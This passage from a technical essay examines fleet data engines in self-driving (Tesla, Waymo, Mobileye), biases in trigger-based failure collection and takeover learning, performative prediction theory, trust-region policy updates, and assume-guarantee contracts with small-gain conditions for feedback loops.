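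pharath, in *Tesla AI day 2021*, an unofficial transcript of a later event, gives an example of one request to the fleet. A lorry had dropped snow in front of a Tesla's cameras, and the network lost track of the car ahead. The team asked the fleet for similar clips and labelled 10,000 of them within a week, a job that it said would have taken people several months. It did the same for about 200 conditions. These are Tesla's own figures.

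### Company accounts since 2025

By 2025, Tesla had replaced its separate modules with one end-to-end network. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team, said that the fleet produces more driving data than Tesla could store. Tesla selects from it using explicit triggers, small networks that detect particular scenarios, and comparisons between what the model predicted and what happened. The rare scenes he presented as training data came from manual driving, so Tesla's software had not reached those states by itself.

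In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy showed a clip in which a driver had intervened because the car came close to a person walking a dog. Tesla replayed the scene with newer software in a learned simulator, and the car left the person more room. Elluswamy called evaluation the hardest problem in self-driving, partly because fixing one fault can cause another.

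Waymo's passenger service has no driver to take over. Instead, a model called the Critic flags poor driving, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo then generates better behaviour for the same events, trains on it, and tests the result in simulation before a safety review and release. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds reports from riders and communities as another way to find failures.

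The Critic, the simulator and the driving software all derive from one Waymo model. Waymo writes that without a good Critic the driving software would risk "grading its own homework", but a weakness in the shared model could affect both the software and the Critic. If that model failed to detect a school bus's stop arm, the car might drive past it and the Critic might not flag the error. Outside reports, such as the one from Austin's school district after Waymo's school-bus update, do not depend on the model, so even a few of them are valuable.

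Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) argues that more data are "necessary, but not sufficient", since most driving is routine. Its tool, Meteor, starts from a failure, such as a missed object lying on the road. It generates a hypothesis about the cause, such as the detector being weak on low objects with little contrast, and searches stored drives for cases that would confirm or refute it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, describe this as separating the discovery of failures from their resolution. Once a person or system has flagged one failure, the search could find related failures that no trigger flagged. Mobileye's announcement gives examples but no measured reduction in failures.

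NVIDIA sells tools for the same cycle. Its 2026 announcement, carried by Pipeline, includes tools for closed-loop training and software that rebuilds fleet recordings as 3D scenes. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) contrasts Tesla's event-triggered collection with Waymo's emphasis on simulation. According to the survey, Tesla's approach provides wide exposure to real conditions but has weak reproducibility.

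### A silent model and a careful driver

Shadow mode records the states reached by whoever is driving, which may differ from those the new model would reach. Suppose the new controller from the earlier lane example runs in shadow mode, with the perception module that is exact only up to 0.3 metres, while the driver keeps the car within 0.2 metres of the centre. Software that compares their commands will find that the new controller steers more gently, but it would find the same difference if perception were perfect everywhere. The shadow log is therefore the same whether the car would settle safely at 0.5 metres or leave its lane under the new controller.

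Tesla's presenters acknowledged a similar limit at AI Day, saying that simulation is "pretty much the only way" to get data reliably when the data depend on the car's actions.

If the new software drives, the engine records the states the car reaches, but only until a supervising driver intervenes. Suppose the driver takes over whenever the car is more than 0.4 metres off-centre. The clips then contain offsets up to about 0.42 metres, and retraining makes perception exact up to there. The controller still takes the car towards 0.5 metres, so the driver takes over at the same point on the next drive, and the log never includes the images between 0.42 and 0.5 metres that perception needs. Counting takeovers doesn't reveal the fault, because a car with perfect perception would also pass 0.4 metres on its way to 0.5, and the driver would take over just as often.

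DAgger avoids this loss of data because its expert labels the learner's states without stopping the drive. On a public road, that would mean letting a car drift towards a collision to label those states, so supervision there means losing some data.

### When 85% fewer flagged failures means 45% fewer failures

Triggers also catch some kinds of failure much more often than others. Suppose a fleet has 100 failures of kind A, such as braking too late behind a car, and 100 of kind B, such as passing cyclists too closely. Drivers notice A, so the triggers catch 80% of it, but they catch only 5% of B. Retraining on the clips removes 90% of A and none of B:

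| | Kind A | Kind B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures before retraining | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged before retraining | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Failures after retraining | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Flagged after retraining | 8 | 5 | 13 |

Flagged failures fall by 85%, but actual failures fall by only 45%. In general, let kind $i$ occur $n_i$ times, let triggers catch a share $q_i$ of it, and let a share $r_i$ remain after retraining. Then

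$$\text{measured share remaining} = \frac{\sum_i q_i n_i r_i}{\sum_i q_i n_i}, \qquad \text{true share remaining} = \frac{\sum_i n_i r_i}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

The measured figure gives extra weight to the kinds of failure that triggers catch well. Those kinds also supply most of the training clips, so retraining tends to help them most, and the figure is too optimistic.

The next round has the same bias. Eight of the 13 new clips (62%) are of kind A, although kind A now makes up only 9% of failures. An engineer who sorted the clips by type would probably conclude that late braking was still the main problem.

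If engineers know the catch rates, they can correct the total by dividing each count by its rate: $8/0.8 + 5/0.05 = 110$. To estimate the rates, they need people to check a random sample of ordinary driving. A 1% sample would contain about one failure of kind B, too few to estimate its catch rate. Even with a known rate of 5%, five flagged cases could come from anywhere between about 30 and 230 actual failures. If the triggers never catch a kind of failure, engineers cannot correct its count.

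### Learning from takeovers that come too late

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used data from human takeovers of production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. An end-to-end network drove the vehicles under human supervision, and the 30 seconds before and after each takeover were saved. This produced 11,162 usable clips.

Their network plans six seconds ahead, which makes the clips awkward to imitate. A six-second path that starts three seconds before a takeover contains three seconds of the network's own driving, perhaps straight towards a pedestrian, and then three seconds of human correction. Copying that path teaches the network to correct late. If the driver took over without a good reason, copying it discourages a reasonable plan.

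Ren and colleagues therefore changed the training targets:

1. They shifted the human's correction earlier by between half a second and 2.5 seconds, and added random variations of the network's own plans.
2. They trained a second network to score all these paths. It learned to prefer paths like those in ordinary driving, and to give a lower score to the recorded path just before a takeover.
3. In the six seconds before each takeover, they replaced the recorded path if another scored clearly higher. This changed about a third of the targets they checked.
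4. They retrained the planning part of the driving network on the new targets.

They tested the networks in 3D reconstructions of other takeover clips. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of successful runs:

| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed network | After copying the takeovers | After training on changed targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
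| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 (71%) | 442 (75%) | 479 (82%) |

Plain copying helped overall but did slightly worse than the deployed network in two kinds of scene. Those losses were only five scenes and one scene, so they are weak evidence that copying does harm. The changed targets' advantage over plain copying is more convincing because it appears in every row.

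The deployed network succeeded in 71% of the scenes, even though all of them came from takeover logs. Navigation accounted for 36% of the original takeovers, but a car that missed its turn could still pass because the test checked mainly for collisions and invalid outputs. Some drivers had probably also intervened unnecessarily.

More importantly, the test scenes went through the same filter as the training clips. Failures fell 37%, from 171 to 108, but this corresponds to the flagged row in the invented example, not to all failures. No closed-loop test covered drives without a takeover, where the retrained network might have improved or worsened. The surrounding vehicles also repeated their recorded motion.

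In another version, Ren and colleagues trained the planner directly to get high scores from the scoring network, and the planner succeeded in 77% of scenes. They suspect that it moved away from the kinds of path the scoring network had been trained on, which would be a small case of closed-loop shift between two networks during training.

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used language to supply the missing label before a takeover. In the CARLA simulator, an expert program took over from the driving network, SimLingo, when it predicted a collision within a second, for instance. For the second before each takeover, SimLingo had no target path, only a target sentence such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. SimLingo bases its driving partly on the text it generates, so a better sentence can change the driving. Together with practice in reconstructed takeover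 scenes, this raised the driving score on Bench2Drive by 4.9 points to 89.7 and the average time to collision by 12%. The expert program ran the whole time and could have labelled every step, as in DAgger, whereas a human driver provides no such labels before taking over.

The choice of scenes can also bias data collected in a simulator. *TakeAD* (2025) collected takeovers only in scenario types with an average driving score below 60. This saves computation but leaves out failures in scenarios that usually go well.

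### Failures that nobody flags

The best argument for data engines is that nobody can list rare events in advance. A team writing test scenarios might well omit snow falling off a lorry, but a takeover trigger can catch it without anyone having described it. Some triggers, however, depend on someone imagining the situation first. When a listener asked whether software could write triggers, Karpathy replied that general ones would not represent the error modes correctly, and that a person has to think of something like a tunnel entrance.

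A fleet also cannot collect every combination of conditions. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights, is an edge case. If each such combination counts as a separate event, the list of edge cases is endless. Waymo writes that it is "impossible to find every edge case on the road", and uses simulation to look for others.

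Some failures set off no trigger. If a car passes a cyclist too closely and nothing happens, the driver may not react, and an old and a new network trained on similar data may both classify the pass as safe. Human supervision can also hide problems. Waymo claims that driving without a human reveals situations that people "might unconsciously smooth over", for example by slowing down before the software has to deal with them.

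Tesla's *AI & Robotics*, a page advertising talks in autumn 2025, says that as driving networks approach human performance, their failures become harder to find on the road and to reproduce. If a release halves the failure rate, the fleet has to drive twice as far to record the same number of failures.

A new release can also make the old clips less relevant. Suppose the previous planner drove one second behind other cars, and its clips are full of late braking. The new planner keeps three seconds. Replaying the old clips puts it one second behind the car ahead, where it now rarely goes. Other drivers also cut into the longer gap, which rarely happens in the old clips. Hard-braking alerts become harder to interpret, since fewer of them could mean that the car anticipates better or that it fails to brake when it should. Clips from the new release would supply the missing cut-ins, but retraining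 on them might change the following distance again.

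## Performative prediction: whether repeated retraining settles

A planner that keeps a longer gap to the car ahead records more clips of other cars cutting in, and retraining on those clips may change the gap again. *Performative prediction* is the theory of when such repeated retraining settles. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

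Suppose a model forecasts cut-ins per hour, and the car leaves more room when the forecast is higher. With a forecast of zero there is one cut-in per hour, and each forecast cut-in causes another 0.5. Retraining then moves the forecast from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2. At 2 the forecast matches the data it causes, so retraining returns the same model. If each forecast cut-in caused another 1.2 instead, the forecasts would run 1, 2.2, 3.64 and keep growing until the number of drivers on the road limited the cut-ins.

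### Why weak feedback dies out

Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of the data when a model with parameters $\theta$ is deployed. Its *sensitivity* is $\varepsilon$ if, for any two models,

$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\| .$$

$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other. *Repeated risk minimisation* is retraining in which each new model has the lowest average loss $\ell$ on the data from the last one:

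$$\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The theorem requires the loss to be *strongly convex*, meaning that its gradient grows by at least $\gamma$ for each unit of distance from the minimum. The loss must also be *smooth*, meaning that the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ when the parameters or a data point move by one unit. Retraining then settles on a single model from any starting point if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$. In the cut-in example, 0.5 meets this condition and 1.2 does not.

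The proof compares what happens to two different models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, after one retraining:

1. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$.
2. By smoothness, the average gradient at any fixed model differs between the two datasets by at most $\beta\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$.
3. At $G(\theta')$ the gradient on the second dataset is zero, so on the first it is at most that amount. (If the minimum lies on the edge of the permitted range, a similar inequality does the job.)
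4. By strong convexity, a point with so small a gradient lies close to the first dataset's minimum:

$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\| .$$

If the factor is below 1, every retraining brings the two models closer together, and all starting points lead to the same place.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if any one assumption is missing. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained forecast alternates between 0 and 1 for ever. Driving software has many thresholds like this. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that, above the limit, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard in the worst case as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game. The convergence theorem,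 like DAgger's guarantee, also needs a convexity that neural networks lack. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly avoids this requirement by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, drop the limit on sensitivity. They keep the models from all rounds and pick one at random for each use. If a no-regret algorithm produced the models, this mixture is stable, meaning that no single model would have a noticeably lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. As with DAgger, retraining on all the data so far is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex. In the alternating example, this procedure's forecasts approach one half.

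This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it assumes bounded losses. Bounding the losses may mean limiting the parameters, and a model can be stable simply because it has reached the limit. Suppose software caps the runaway cut-in forecast at 20 per hour, and the car then encounters 25 per hour. The best permitted forecast is still 20, so the model is stable even though its forecast is too low by five cut-ins per hour.

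### Inputs that move and answers that move

Much of the earlier trouble with perception came from covariate shift, which retraining handles differently. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the average outcome for input $x$ is $s(x) + c\,h(x)$, where $h$ is the deployed model, $s$ is a part that no model affects, and $c$ is the strength of the feedback. With squared error, retraining gives

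$$f_{t+1}(x) = s(x) + c\,f_t(x),$$

which settles when $c$ is between $-1$ and 1. The frequency of each input does not appear in this equation. If the model can represent any function, the best forecast for one input depends only on the outcomes for that input, however often it occurs.

Under covariate shift the correct labels stay the same, so $c$ is zero and a single retraining would be enough. But Hardt also assumes that every deployment produces the same set of possible inputs. The log that stopped at 0.2 metres violates this assumption, as do clips that end when a driver takes over at 0.4 metres. For perception, the main danger is that the retraining data never includes some of the inputs it needs. For prediction and planning, whose labels include other people's reactions, the correct labels can change as well.

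Hardt's remedy for strong feedback is *regularisation*, a penalty $\delta$ on large forecasts that divides the right-hand side by $1+\delta$. With $c = 1.2$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the runaway cut-in forecast settles at 3.3 per hour, but the car then meets 5 per hour, so the forecast is a third too low. In Hardt's leading example, a video platform that predicts watch time, the regularised model still ranks the videos correctly, but a planner uses the number itself. Hardt also gives a formula for recovering the stable model of the unpenalised problem, but here it gives an impossible rate of minus five cut-ins per hour.

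### Stable, best and safe

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data it causes. The best model, which Perdomo and colleagues call *performatively optimal*, has the lowest loss when each model is scored on its own data. They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the forecast chance of heads is $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the true chance is $\tfrac12 + (\mu+\varepsilon\theta)X$. The stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the best has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both 0.2:

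| Model | Forecast for $X=1$ | True chance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Best | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The best model's forecast exaggerates the coin's bias, because a more confident forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Retraining the model on the data it produces would undo the exaggeration. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the best model and the model that retraining settles on are close together when sensitivity is low.

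Neither a stable model nor the best model necessarily leads to good driving. In the invented merge, the van makes room 40% of the time if the car always waits and 70% if it always pulls in. Suppose a reckless planner pulls in whenever the forecast is at least 50%. A 40% forecast makes the car wait and a 70% forecast makes it pull in, so both forecasts are correct and stable. The 70% forecast is the best model because its squared error is 0.21, against 0.24 for the other, but with it the car pulls in front of a van that does not make room in 300 of every thousand merges.

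### Two teams retraining at once

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to several learners, where each learner's data depend on all the learners' models. Its examples are competing firms, such as navigation apps whose combined route advice determines travel times, but modules in one car can affect each other in the same way.

Let $a$ be the gap that a planner keeps and $b$ the predictor's forecast of cut-ins, both in arbitrary units. More expected cut-ins call for a longer gap, and a longer gap attracts more cut-ins. Each module refits to the mean of its own data, which the other module has shifted:

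$$a' = 1 + p\,b, \qquad b' = 1 + q\,a .$$

With $p = 2$ and both values starting at zero:

| Round | $a$ if $q=0.4$ | $b$ if $q=0.4$ | $a$ if $q=0.6$ | $b$ if $q=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.4 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 22.3 | 11.9 |
| 20 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 77.9 | 41.5 |
| 40 | 14.8 | 6.9 | 560 | 299 |

Over two rounds, any distance from the equilibrium is multiplied by $pq$. This product is 0.8 in the first case, which settles at 15 and 7, and 1.2 in the second, which never settles. Retraining the modules in turn instead of together gives the same product. If either team freezes the other's module and retrains its own, the retrained module reaches its final value in one step. Both teams could therefore find their own modules stable in this test even though the full stack diverges when both are retrained.

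Hardt's general result for linear retraining confirms the dividing line. In finite dimensions, retraining settles from every start exactly when the largest eigenvalue of the feedback matrix, in absolute value, is below 1. Here that eigenvalue is $\sqrt{pq}$. Narang and colleagues' condition covers nonlinear cases but is stricter. For squared error it requires $p^2+q^2 < 1$, but the pair that settles has $p^2+q^2 = 4.16$. Measuring $b$ in units that make the two influences equal lowers the sum only to 1.6, so a stack can fail this condition and still settle.

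A stable equilibrium is different from a Nash equilibrium, in which each learner accounts for how its own model changes its own data. When teams simply retrain on the latest logs, they reach a stable equilibrium if their models settle at all.

### Neighbours who adapt slowly

So far the data have responded to the current model at once. Drivers may take months to learn that a certain kind of car always leaves room. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the model. In their simplest example all the data have one value $d$, and

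$$d' = 1 + \varepsilon d + \varepsilon\theta .$$

Retraining sets $\theta$ to the latest $d$, so each round multiplies the change by $2\varepsilon$, and the process settles only if $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Without memory, $\varepsilon$ only had to be below 1. In general, memory tightens the condition from $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$ to $\varepsilon < 1/(1+\beta/\gamma)$.

Waiting for the drivers to adapt before each retraining can help or hurt, depending on $\varepsilon$. Under a fixed model, $d$ approaches $(1+\varepsilon\theta)/(1-\varepsilon)$, so each delayed retraining multiplies the change by $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.4$, waiting lowers the factor from 0.8 to 0.67, so the team needs fewer retrainings but more time on the road. For $\varepsilon = 0.6$, waiting raises it from 1.2 to 1.5, so each correction overshoots further. A short trial can also mislead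 in this second case, because each unit of change in the model moves the data by 0.6 straight after a release, which looks safe, but eventually by 1.5.

### From changed actions to changed states

Performative prediction takes the sensitivity as given, but for a policy we can bound the shift using how often the update changes an action. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the version of performative prediction with memory resembles a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which each action affects the next state.

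That field usually weights step $t$ of a run by $\lambda^t$, with a *discount factor* $\lambda$ slightly below 1. Suppose the old and new policies choose different actions with probability at most $\alpha$ in every state. As in the proof for compounding error, two runs from the same start have then separated by step $t$ with probability at most $\alpha t$. Averaging over the discounted steps gives

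$$TV(\text{old states}, \text{new states}) \le (1-\lambda)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\lambda^t\,\alpha t = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{1-\lambda} .$$

With $\lambda = 0.99$, changing one action in a thousand can shift the distribution by up to 9.9%. A detector with a logged error rate of 1%, weighted in the same way, then has an error rate of at most 10.9% under the new policy. Engineers can calculate this bound without driving the new policy. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows that $\alpha$ can even be the average over the old policy's states, which engineers can measure by running the new policy on the log.

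The factor is so large that changing one action in a hundred raises the bound to 99%. If both policies are deterministic, even the smallest difference in steering angle counts as a complete disagreement, so the bound is useful for steering only if the policies add random noise. If that noise has a spread of one degree, two policies whose average angles differ by 0.03 degrees disagree about 1.2% of the time.

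Kakade and Langford (2002) built an algorithm on this reasoning in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. In *conservative policy iteration*, the new policy follows an improved candidate with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy otherwise. Let $g$ be the average gain from letting the candidate choose one action, measured on the old policy's states, and let $G$ be the largest gain or loss in any state. A simplified form of their bound is

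$$\text{improvement} \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\lambda}\left(g - \frac{2\lambda\alpha}{1-\lambda}\,G\right).$$

The second term is the largest loss that the shift in states can cause. It grows with $\alpha^2$, while the gain grows only with $\alpha$, so a small enough step always helps. The step that maximises the bound is very small. If $g$ is a tenth of $G$ and $\lambda$ is 0.99, the new policy should follow the candidate about once in 4,000 actions.

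### What trust regions leave out

A *trust region* limits how far one update may move the policy. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) start from a bound of the same kind in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. In theory, they penalise the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state, with a coefficient that guarantees improvement. They report that this coefficient would make the steps very small, so the practical algorithm instead caps the average divergence over sampled states at a value chosen by hand. It also estimates the gain from a finite sample and approximates the divergence with a quadratic.

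Their experiments used a cap of 0.01. By a standard inequality, that cap allows the policies to disagree about 7% of the time on average, and with $\lambda = 0.99$ the bound on the state shift is then 7. Since no shift can exceed 1, the cap guarantees nothing about the inputs that other modules will receive. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) drops the cap in its best-known version. That version removes the reward for changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion, typically 20%, but does not prevent larger changes. These methods often train well, but without the guarantee that motivated them.

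All of them also assume that nothing else changes. If the perception team ships a new detector while the planner is training, the planner's inputs shift, and its step size does not limit how much.

### An oscillator with a network in the loop

One control paper treats the shift as a problem of its own. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, separates three errors in a network trained on recordings and then used in a feedback loop:

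- The *closed-loop identification error* arises during recording. An existing controller has to keep the machine stable, so its commands correlate with the disturbances it corrects, and the network learns some of the noise as if it were physics.
- The *action error* arises on deployment, when the network's commands move the machine away from the recorded states.
- The *tracking error* remains when the network keeps learning, because the ideal parameters move along with the machine's state.

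For the action error, Lippi derives an approximate shift of $(I-\Phi)^{-1}\Lambda\tilde\theta$, where $\Lambda\tilde\theta$ is the deviation that the parameter error adds at each step and $\Phi$ is the share of an existing deviation that remains at the next step. The lane example follows the same formula, since adding 0.1 metres per step while a share of $1-k$ remains gives an offset of $0.1/k$. The formula stops working beyond 0.3 metres, where the faulty perception output no longer changes. All of the deviation then remains, so $\Phi$ equals 1 and the predicted shift is infinite.

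Lippi's remedy is continued learning with *time-scale separation*. A conventional controller settles the machine quickly, and the network's weights change slowly enough that each update acts on a machine that has practically settled. For gradient descent, the learning rate must stay below $2/L$, where $L$ bounds the curvature of the loss. Nobody can calculate $L$ for a real network in operation, so the experiment limits the size of each gradient instead. There is also an "identifiability trap", in which a well-stabilised machine hardly moves and so gives the network little to learn from, as does a recording of a skilled driver.

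The test is a simulated joint with position $x$, command $u$ and noise $w$:

$$x' = 1.05\,x + 0.15\,x^3 + u + w .$$

The network has eight hidden units and learned from 150 samples of a gentle motion with an amplitude of 0.3. At that size the cubic term is about 0.004, well below the noise. Lippi then asked for a much larger motion. With its weights frozen, the network diverged in 64 of 100 trials. The table of errors covers the other 36:

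| Controller | Mean squared tracking error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With the frozen network | 0.122 |
| With a network that keeps learning | 0.004 |
| The same, learning too slowly | 0.710 |
| The same, learning too fast, without the gradient limit | 19.3 |

Leaving out the divergent trials makes the frozen network look better than it was. A greater problem is that the task itself required the larger motion, so much of the shift came from the new target. The network would have met an unfamiliar cubic force even if its own commands had been harmless. Repeating the trial with the original gentle motion would isolate the effect of deployment. A classical adaptive controller also reached an error of 0.006, so there is little reason to prefer the network to older methods on this machine. The bad results at both extremes of the learning rate are more useful, because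 they show that continued learning helps only at a suitable rate.

### Measuring sensitivity in a driving stack

None of these works measures $\varepsilon$ in a working car or robot. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records but simulated the applicants' reactions, as did Brown and colleagues. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) cites a measurement of a related quantity in online search. The nearest equivalent in robotics is probably Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' bound on how far other agents move when a safety margin changes, which they calculated for simulated agents. Brown and colleagues write that there is "no clear way to verify in practice" that a fixed response exists, let alone how sensitive it is, and they advise reading the convergence theorems as conditional statements.

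A company should still be able to estimate sensitivity by running two releases side by side on the same roads. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) defines sensitivity through the difference in prediction errors between two models' data, and the company could collect both datasets. Running the releases at the same time would cancel out the effects of weather and season. But the comparison would miss reactions to the fleet as a whole, because a driver who has learned to cut in front of one release will try it on the other.

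Hardt's method needs only two successive retrainings, because the second change divided by the first gives the feedback strength. In the cut-in forecasts, steps of 1 and 0.5 give 0.5. But this works only if nothing else changes between rounds, and in a stack the other teams are retraining too. In the diverging pair of modules, the planner's gap goes from 0 to 1, 3, 4.2 and 6.6. These are changes of 1, 2, 1.2 and 2.4, so the ratio alternates between 2 and 0.6. A planning team that compared the second and third changes would get 0.6 and wrongly conclude that retraining was about to settle.

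## Whether component contracts can account for the feedback

The planning team that wrongly expected its retraining to settle had looked only at its own module. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats such mistakes as a general hazard of studying parts one at a time. She argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is a property of the whole system, and that an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification.

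### Working parts and a lost spacecraft

Leveson's first example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs normally produced brief false signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software engineers had understood such signals to mean that the spacecraft had landed, so the software shut down the descent engines. The spacecraft crashed even though both the legs and the software met their requirements.

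According to Leveson, engineers who analyse parts separately assume that each part behaves the same alone as in the whole, and that no feedback loops connect the parts. A lane detector and a steering controller break both assumptions. Leveson calls safety an *emergent* property, one that exists only at the level of the whole system. In her example, nobody can tell whether a valve is safe without knowing the plant around it.

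This could support a weak or a strong claim about learned modules in a loop. The weak claim is that testing modules on logged data does not establish that the vehicle is safe. The invented car from the start proves this, since both of its modules passed their tests and it still left its lane. The strong claim is that no set of contracts for the separate modules could establish safety.

Leveson's text supports the weak claim much better than the strong one. She writes that nobody can assess a component's safety in isolation, but a set of contracts also specifies how the components fit together. She proposes constraining the components and their interactions, which is close to writing contracts. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also reject the sociologist Charles Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly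 linked systems. They argue that engineers can prevent whole classes of accidents without predicting every scenario, and can often loosen the links between parts. Air traffic control does this by keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time.

A contract could have caught the lander's fault. The software's contract would have assumed no landing signal before touchdown, and the legs' contract would have listed the false signals, so the two would not have matched. But this works only if somebody thinks to include the false signals in the legs' contract.

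### Contracts that depend on each other

In a chain of modules, contracts are easy to combine. If perception's guarantee satisfies planning's assumption, and planning's guarantee satisfies control's assumption, the whole chain works. In a loop, perception's guarantee depends on the car staying near the centre of the lane, which depends on perception. *Compositional Construction of Approximate Abstractions of Interconnected Control Systems* (2015) notes that this kind of reasoning is always correct when the dependencies are not circular, but needs extra conditions when they are.

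*Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* (Saoud, Girard and Fribourg, 2021) gives an example of a component whose output starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to the square root of its input. If the input stays at zero, so does the output, and the component meets the contract "zero in, zero out". When the output is fed back as the input, it can stay at zero, but it can also follow $t^2/4$, which grows at a rate of $t/2$, the square root of $t^2/4$, and reaches 4 after four seconds. The component still meets its contract, because its input stops being zero at the same moment as its output.

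A delay removes the problem. If the output takes one second to reach the input, the input is zero for the first second, so the output is too. The input is then zero for the next second, and so on. Saoud and colleagues generalise this as *strong satisfaction*, which requires that whenever the assumption has held up to now, the guarantee holds for at least a little longer. They prove that a system with feedback is safe if every component meets its contract, at least one component in each loop meets it strongly, and some technical conditions hold. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) makes the same distinction for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps, where ordinary contracts are enough for a chain but generally not for feedback.

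Driving software has a suitable delay, because a steering command can only affect later images. The step-by-step proof for perception contracts relies on this.

### The small-gain condition

The *gain* of a module is the most its output can grow for each unit of growth in its input. Let $x$ be the largest offset from the lane's centre so far, in metres, and $e$ the largest perception error. Suppose engineers have established that

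$$e \le 0.05 + 0.5\,x \qquad\text{and}\qquad x \le 0.2 + 1.2\,e .$$

Perception has a gain of 0.5 and the steering has a gain of 1.2. Substituting the first inequality into the second gives

$$x \le 0.2 + 1.2\,(0.05 + 0.5\,x) = 0.26 + 0.6\,x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x \le \frac{0.26}{0.4} = 0.65 .$$

The *small-gain condition* requires the product of the gains around the loop, here 0.6, to be below 1. Because of the delay, the argument can proceed one step at a time. If the offset has stayed within 0.65 metres, the error has stayed within 0.375, so the next offset is at most $0.2 + 1.2 \times 0.375 = 0.65$. Dean and colleagues' bound for a vehicle near its training data has the same form.

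Saoud and colleagues derive this result from contracts. *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts* also derives it, from contracts with an adjustable number. The inequality for $e$ is such a contract, since it guarantees a different error limit for each offset. The contracts themselves therefore include the feedback, and the strong claim is false as a matter of logic. A small gain is in effect a measurable version of the loose links that Leveson and her co-authors recommend.

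Suppose a new controller raises the steering gain from 1.2 to 2. The product of the two gains is then 1, and the substitution gives $x \le 0.3 + x$, which is true of every offset. The car may still be safe, but these contracts no longer prove it. To guarantee that the car stays within 0.8 metres, the perception team would have to reduce its gain from 0.5 to about 0.31.

If the control team had agreed to a maximum gain of 1.2, it would have rejected the new controller before installing it. According to Saoud and colleagues, one of the main advantages of contracts is that a team can replace a component without endangering the rest of the system, provided the new one meets the same contract.

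### Who measures the gains, and where

Each team can measure its gain without the other's module. The perception team can place a camera at known offsets and record the errors. The control team can add artificial errors to the true offset in a simulator and record how far the car moves. The perception team still has to choose which offsets to test.

The earlier car with the gentle controller shows how much this choice matters. Its perception module never outputs more than 0.3 metres, its controller would settle at 0.5 metres with perfect perception, and its steering gain is 1.

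| Offsets tested | Largest perception error | Perception gain | Calculated limit on the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 m (the log) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 m |
| Up to 0.5 m | 0.2 m | 0.40 | 0.83 m |
| Up to 0.8 m | 0.5 m | 0.63 | 1.33 m |
| Up to 1.6 m | 1.3 m | 0.81 | 2.67 m |

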